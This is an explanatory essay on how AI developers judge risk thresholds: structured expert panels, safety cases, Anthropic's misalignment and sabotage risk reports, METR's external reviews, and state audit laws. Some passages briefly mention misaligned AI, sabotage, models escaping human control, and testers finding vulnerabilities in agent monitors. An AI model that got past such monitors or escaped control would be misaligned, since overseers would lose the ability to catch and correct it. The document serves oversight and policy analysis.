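People can use even an uncertain estimate to find out what they disagree about. Ruth put the chance of an attack on the water supply at 4% and Tom put it at 15%. Suppose they compare their inputs and find that both give each attempt a 4% chance of success (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4). Ruth expects one attempt a year and Tom expects four, which accounts for the whole difference (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%). Since they agree on the chance of success, they need better intelligence on who wants to attack the water supply, not a debate about the model's hacking skills.

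A rough number is also enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%, and at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, these safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. If the experts' figures were ten times too high, the safeguards would still prevent 85, which would justify considerable expense.

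The same forecasts would not help much in deciding whether a risk was below a limit of 0.1% a year, because a company could find plenty of qualified people on either side of the limit. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

For now, probabilities are therefore more useful for setting tiers than for replacing them. A developer can use its estimates to choose a capability threshold and compare safeguards, while using a simple test to decide when the safeguards apply. For example, if new intelligence doubled the expected number of attacks on the water supply, a model that could solve only the third hacking task would exceed the limit of 0.12. Ruth and Tom would then have a documented reason to lower the threshold.

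## Which procedures and outside checks make threshold judgments more reliable?

A company can estimate a risk carefully and still make a bad decision if it chooses how to use the estimates after seeing them. It can guard against this by setting the procedure beforehand and letting outsiders check the result.

### One decision from question to review

Suppose a developer's new model, Heron, may be close to the company's threshold for biological weapons. The threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic scientific training make a known weapon. Ruth and Tom join a panel with a virologist, a professional forecaster, and a biosecurity specialist from outside the company.

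The panel first turns the threshold into a question with a numerical answer. Of every 100 novice teams attempting a harmless laboratory project that requires similar skills, how many more would finish within eight weeks using Heron without safeguards than using no AI model? The company's leaders decide that 10 more teams would count as significant help. Evidence can't determine that number, so they record it as a value judgment and give their reasons.

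Before anyone tests Heron, staff write down which tests they will run, which tools the model may use, and how they will combine repeated scores. They also agree to use the median of the panel's estimates. Earlier panels underestimated by up to 3 teams, and better tools might help 2 more teams before the next review. The company will therefore switch on stronger safeguards if the estimate reaches 5 teams (10 − 3 − 2).

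The panel members then read the test results, and each independently writes down a best guess, a range, and the evidence for both. They meet to compare their reasoning, and then each privately makes a second estimate.

| Assessor | First estimate | Main evidence recorded | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | A model barely helped novices in an earlier trial | 4 |
| Forecaster | 4 | Experts overestimated the gains in past trials | 5 |
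| Virologist | 6 | Heron found most of the errors in a troubleshooting test | 7 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 9 | Heron greatly improved novices' written plans | 9 |
| Tom | 18 | Heron matched experts on a written exam | 12 |

In discussion, the panel finds two mistakes. Tom had imagined teams with laboratory experience, although the question was about novices, and Ruth had relied on a trial of a much older model. Both revise their estimates, though the panelists don't have to agree. The median rises from 6 to 7. The panel's best guess is therefore that Heron has not crossed the threshold of 10, but the median is above 5, so the company switches on the safeguards.

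Tom still thinks Heron has crossed the threshold. The file includes his estimate and reasons, so if a later trial finds 12 extra successes, the company will know whose reasoning to study. The panel will meet again in three months, or sooner if Heron gets better tools or there are new trial results.

### The evidence for each step

| Step | Fault it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Precise question | Assessors answer different questions | Established practice among drug makers |
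| Criteria fixed before testing | Staff move the line after seeing the result | Established practice in clinical trials |
| Private estimates, discussion, second estimates | People copy the first speaker, or miss evidence that others have | Experiments on other subjects |
| Evidence beside each estimate | Ratings have nothing behind them | Established practice among drug makers |
| Recorded dissent | A single verdict hides disagreement | Plausible |
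| Margin below the threshold | The cut-off is finer than the evidence | Established practice in engineering |
| Review date | The estimate goes out of date | Established practice among drug makers |

Making private estimates, discussing them and then estimating again is the procedure with the best support, because researchers have found that it made answers more accurate. However, most of their questions were not about rare disasters, and hardly anyone has tested the method on frontier AI.

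"Established practice" is a weaker recommendation. Drug regulators ask for narrow questions and written evidence because inspectors saw problems without them, but no published study shows that this improved ratings. Clinical researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering result later. AI developers face the same temptation, so the practice should transfer well.

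The margin is harder to borrow from engineering. An engineer can often calculate one from the measured strength of a material, but Heron's developer has only a few past panels to go by. Recording dissent takes almost no effort, but it helps only if somebody later compares the dissenter's estimate with what happened. None of these steps would reveal a danger that all five panel members overlooked.

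### What a safety case adds

The panel has decided that Heron needs safeguards, but not whether they are good enough. To argue that they are, the developer can write a safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

Suppose the main claim is that Heron, with its safeguards, would help fewer than 1 extra team in 100 succeed. The panel estimated 7 in 100 without safeguards. If filters block nine in ten of the teams' attempts to get help, the figure falls to about 0.7. But the argument also needs the claim that the filters cover everyone. If a tenth of attackers could use accounts exempt from the filters, the figure would be 7 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1), or 1.33, and the main claim would fail. Once the developer has written down the claim about coverage, a reviewer can ask for the list of exempt accounts. This sort of gap in coverage left Anthropic's filters off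 for contractors' chats.

Google and OpenAI use safety cases at different points. Under Google's framework, a safety case helps assess remaining risk once a model reaches a critical capability level, but not at the lower "tracked" levels. Google has to show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before an external release and, for automated AI research but not for misuse, before high-risk internal use as well. OpenAI ties its safety cases to stages in a model's life. It has been developing them for training itself, and *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

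Under Google's approach, staff write a safety case only if they have already decided that a model has reached a critical level. If they wrongly decide that it has not, nobody has to write the argument that might have exposed the mistake. OpenAI's stages avoid this problem because people can easily tell whether a model is about to move to the next stage.

A safety case can also hide subjectivity in its structure, because readers can accept every claim and still reach different conclusions about the risk. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued claim by claim that the risk from misaligned AI was low. Two of its claims were that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely", and that the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment if it existed. One reader might take these to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70%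 chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of at most 0.3%. Another might take them to mean 8% and 55%, which leaves a risk of at most 3.6%, twelve times as high.

If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true and the assessors are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰). A reader who checks the claims one at a time may find nothing wrong and be far too confident in the conclusion.

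Anthropic's seventh claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the most subjective, though it may look like a formality. It means that staff had considered the dangers that matter. The whole argument depends on this claim, but it is much harder to test than a filter.

### Who should judge

Different people can estimate a risk and decide whether to accept it. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. There is a good reason to give a chief executive the final say, since they have to answer for the decision, but they also have a great deal to lose from a delay. Heron's developer could address this by following the rule written before testing unless leaders override it in writing. Leaders couldn't change the panel's estimates.

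Outside reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organizations, the individual reviewers and the managers above them from having a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy advises against choosing reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

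Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last problem is probably the most serious, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

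A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Updates* reports that the nonprofit raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

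That concession seems right. With pooled funding, reviewers would not lose a client by writing a harsh review. But someone other than the developer would also have to choose the reviewer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who examines them, and that experts see this as a threat to independence.

A developer can also ask an AI model to review its risk assessment. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. Such a review may catch a gap in the reasoning, but Claude's own view is weak evidence about whether it is misaligned.

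### When Anthropic has to ask an outsider

Anthropic's policy requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. In August, thezvi pointed out that the Trust had not requested one for that month's report.

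The first condition is circular because a model counts as having crossed the threshold only if Anthropic concludes that it has. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that it hasn't, Anthropic also has no obligation to let an outsider look for the mistake. The second condition has more protection because the board and the trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much. Anthropic also shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who can object.

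A required review may also come too late to affect the decision. At Anthropic, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report before those 30 days end. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

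Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. This is to its credit, but it could stop inviting them when they became inconvenient. A stronger rule would require a review whenever staff could not confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, or once a year.

### What outside reviewers have changed and disputed

Anthropic first tried outside review in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and one by METR. Since then, METR has most clearly influenced how Anthropic describes its evidence. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it. METR found the evidence in the revised draft generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR expected Anthropic to correct its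 summary of the 16-person staff survey, which had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also disputed the February report's reasoning about automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically well before that point, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. It also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

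METR graded five claims in Anthropic's report on the quality of their reasoning and, separately, on whether it agreed with them. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind three, but agreed with four and was uncertain about one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. The separate grades showed weaknesses in Anthropic's case that a single verdict of "agree" would have hidden.

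METR came closer to disputing a verdict in November. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

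The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording is accurate, but it also covers a speed-up of 1.1, so it introduced range compression that was not in the private estimate.

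METR's figures show how hard it is to apply the threshold. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the recent growth of Anthropic's capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since the threshold is a doubling, even an unusually well-informed reviewer could not say which side of it the company was on. A margin like the one Heron's developer used would have settled what to do despite this uncertainty.

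Outside testers can also check a safeguard directly. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. These tests depend less on judgment than reviews of risk ratings do, because a tester who gets past a monitor has shown that it can fail.

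### What reviewers may publish

Reviewers have gained more freedom to publish, though companies still control some of the evidence. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's May review but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the same kind of terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

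In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what such evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

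In METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing. The redactions are more serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

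### Laws and pledges

Three American states are making some of these voluntary checks mandatory. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

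Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government has relied on pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before those standards exist.

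None of these measures clearly tests the quality of a threshold judgment. The state laws rely on frameworks that the developers write themselves. If a framework's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, an auditor can confirm that staff ran the promised tests and that the right person signed the decision, but has no standard for calling the decision wrong. Anthropic's policy explicitly limits the outside review it commissions about once a year to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

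Checking compliance is still worthwhile. An auditor who compared the list of safeguards with system records could have found that the filters for contractors were off. Incident reports and whistleblower protections can also expose a bad judgment, though usually only after it has caused trouble.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection is strong against an audit that simply declares a company safe, but weaker against one that tests the company's judgment on smaller questions. For example, an auditor could give Heron's file to a second panel without showing it the first panel's answers, then compare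 the two panels' medians. The auditor could also check how often later results fell within the first panel's ranges.

### What the checks cost

Careful review can take months. METR's official review of the February report's section on automated research took nine weeks, from March 6 to its publication on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's verdict on the mid-July models appeared in November, just over sixteen weeks after the date it referred to. Reviews this slow come too late to improve the current assessment, though they can improve the next one. A developer can limit the danger by turning on safeguards first and removing them only if the review supports it, but the safeguards will block some harmless users' questions in the meantime.

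A longer procedure also creates more paperwork. Staff who have to justify every estimate may copy the reasons from the previous model's file, and a compliance auditor will find the file complete. A better check is to pick a few estimates at random and ask the people who made them to explain the evidence. A company could also count how often discussion changed an estimate, and how often an estimate led to a decision that management did not want. If neither ever happens, the procedure probably has little effect on estimates or decisions.

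Panelists may be less honest if their judgments will be published. If Tom expects journalists, competitors and lawyers to read his estimate of 12, he may write 9 instead, to stay below the threshold and avoid an argument. Keeping the file secret would let him answer candidly but prevent outsiders from challenging the panel. The developer could publish all five estimates without names and show the complete file to a reviewer. With five panelists, colleagues might still guess which estimate was Tom's, so he would also need protection from retaliation.

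Giving a reviewer the complete file doesn't fully replace publication. Most readers of METR's November assessment have to accept METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, much as they previously had to accept Anthropic's. METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but it can also be wrong, and very few people would be able to notice its mistakes.
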